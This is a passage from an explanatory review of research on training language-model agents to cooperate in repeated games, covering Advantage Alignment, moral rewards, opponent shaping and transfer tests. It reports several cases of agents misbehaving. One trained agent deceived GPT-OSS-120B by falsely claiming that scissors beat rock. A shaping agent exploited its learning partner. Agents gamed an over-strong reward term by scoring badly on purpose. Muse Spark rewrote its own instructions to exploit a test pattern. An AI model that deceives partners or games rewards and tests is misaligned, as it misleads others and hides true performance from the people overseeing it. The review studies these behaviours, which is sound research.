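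In the repeated closed-bag exchange, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, close to the 3 points for steady cooperation. Agents trained without the alignment term averaged 1 point, the score for mutual defection. Training against stored earlier versions of themselves was therefore not enough to make agents cooperate, perhaps because old copies of one increasingly greedy player vary less than the mixed pool of partners that Weis and colleagues used.

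These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for an agent with each kind of training, over eight training runs:

| Agent's training | Partner: own payoff | Partner: total payoff | Partner: Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (GRPO) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Total payoff (GRPO) | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Agents rewarded for the total did almost perfectly with each other but very badly against greedy ones, earning less than the 25 points that the simple honest strategy would have brought them. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, though they took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators. Their average of 41.6 points includes two of the eight runs in which the agents became greedy. If those two runs earned 27.5 points each, the other six averaged about 46.

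When the alignment term was too strong, agents could raise their score by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to win after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up the coins. GPT-5 nano accepted similar claims in a single run. Against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

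This is good evidence that retaliation protects a trained agent, but the comparison with the larger models is uneven. The larger models had no training on the game, and they lost partly because of a factual mistake that has little to do with being too cooperative.

### Rewarding a moral rule

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment still pursue their own payoff. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the goal itself. They trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Its opponent was either tit for tat or another learner. They tried three moral rewards:

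- a utilitarian reward, which is the total of both players' payoffs
- a deontological reward, which ignores the payoffs and takes points off for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round
- a combined reward, which is the model's own payoff minus that penalty.

The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent did, because cooperating takes 1 point from the model and gives the opponent 3, which adds 2 to the total even if the opponent defects. The deontological reward discourages betraying a cooperator but gives no reason to punish a defector. Only the combined reward can favor both cooperating with cooperators and punishing defectors, since under it only the model's own payoff counts after the opponent defects. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play that it had learned from payoffs.

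A model can learn moral preferences from examples instead of by playing games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) worked out the best choices for a selfish player and a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate each. The moral player, which economists call *homo moralis*, gives some weight to what it would earn if the other player acted the same way.

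In a one-shot closed-bag exchange, such a player leaves a full bag for a dealer it knows is honest if that weight is above one half. If it knows the dealer is a cheat, a weight above one third is enough, because the player gains less by leaving an empty bag then. This kind of morality is therefore easier to exploit than ordinary reciprocity.

### Shaping another language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the same small Gemma model to test whether one language model can steer another's training. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS to language models. The ordinary learner updates its weights after each match of 20 rounds, while the shaper updates after every five matches. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome, so the shaper can track changes in the learner's behavior.

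In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each ended up earning 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96, while its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, held steady at a lower rate while the learner kept cooperating, and then cooperated less and less.

The learner could have earned at least 1 point by defecting, but it may have tried defection too rarely by then to discover this. Giving an ordinary learner the running counts without the shaper's longer view did not produce the same exploitation.

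In every run of chicken with two ordinary learners, one always gave way to the other, and they never learned to take turns. A shaper made its partner give way. Friend or Foe borders on chicken, so these problems could also arise there.

Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, two ordinary learners both ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while a shaper led both players to hunt the stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. Every pair learned to cooperate, and the ordinary learner's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86. But when they rewarded the shaper for the total of both payoffs, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

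### Beyond the training game

Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on four other simple repeated games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. However, the models behaved differently when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions, so they had probably learned, in part, to prefer a label. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had learned a general principle.

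Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report broader transfer in *The Memory Curse*. They trained Mistral-7B on written reasoning from a public goods game, selecting examples that took later rounds into account. Training raised the model's cooperation rate by 15 to 79 percentage points across that game and three others when it could see 80 past rounds. The rate reached nearly 100% in a trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, although the move labels used in the dilemma never appeared in training.

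The examples were selected for their reasoning rather than their choices, but they still favored cooperation, which was the outcome in 98% of them. The model also played only against copies of itself, so it may have learned to cooperate with anyone, including players who cheat.

There is less evidence on whether Advantage Alignment transfers. Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and did not test it on any other. When they used the same settings on Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion weights, all three runs broke down and the model began writing malformed replies.

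A model trained to do well with one partner may do poorly with another. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a Qwen model to imitate good play against one type of opponent in a competitive game of hiding and seeking. Against GPT-5.4, which was absent from its training, the model averaged 1.9 points as the seeker and −14.7 as the hider. Because the players' interests were opposed, the result bears on adapting to unfamiliar players rather than on trust.

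Agents rewarded for the team's success can also learn a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Malenfant let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rewrite its own instructions to improve the team's score, without changing its weights. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to look up the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the fact that the dangerous option always looked the most valuable. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

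### Rewarding cooperation or making it pay

Rewarding cooperation directly is simple, and in Trust-and-Split it came closest to the best possible result. It suits agents that work only with partners trained in the same way, such as those of a single company. Among strangers, much depends on which kind of cooperation earns the reward. The table shows how much an agent gains in one round by cooperating instead of defecting, with a pot of 4 in Friend or Foe:

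| What the agent is rewarded for | Bags: honest partner | Bags: cheat | Partner plays Friend | Partner plays Foe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total of both payoffs | +1 | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Own payoff, plus 3 if both cooperate | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for both players' combined payoff has the most reason to cooperate when its partner cheats. In Friend or Foe, it would let a partner who plays Foe take the whole pot, but if its partner played Friend, its choice would not affect its reward. A bonus for mutual cooperation avoids this problem because an agent can't earn it when its partner cheats. With the bonus, an agent cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate, much like a contestant who would feel guilty about cheating.

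The argument for relying on self-interest is that an owner has no reason to abandon the training later. The scores in Trust-and-Split partly support this. If everyone else uses Advantage Alignment, an owner who switches to ordinary training drops from 41.6 points to 30.0. But if everyone else uses ordinary training, an owner who switches to Advantage Alignment loses 1.3 points, so greedy play can also persist. In a market with only these two kinds of agent, Advantage Alignment scores higher once about 10% of partners use it.

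Agents that cooperate unconditionally make it harder for Advantage Alignment to gain its first users, because greedy agents profit most from them. If all the other agents either maximize the total payoff or use Advantage Alignment, an owner does better with a greedy agent until about a third of the others use Advantage Alignment.
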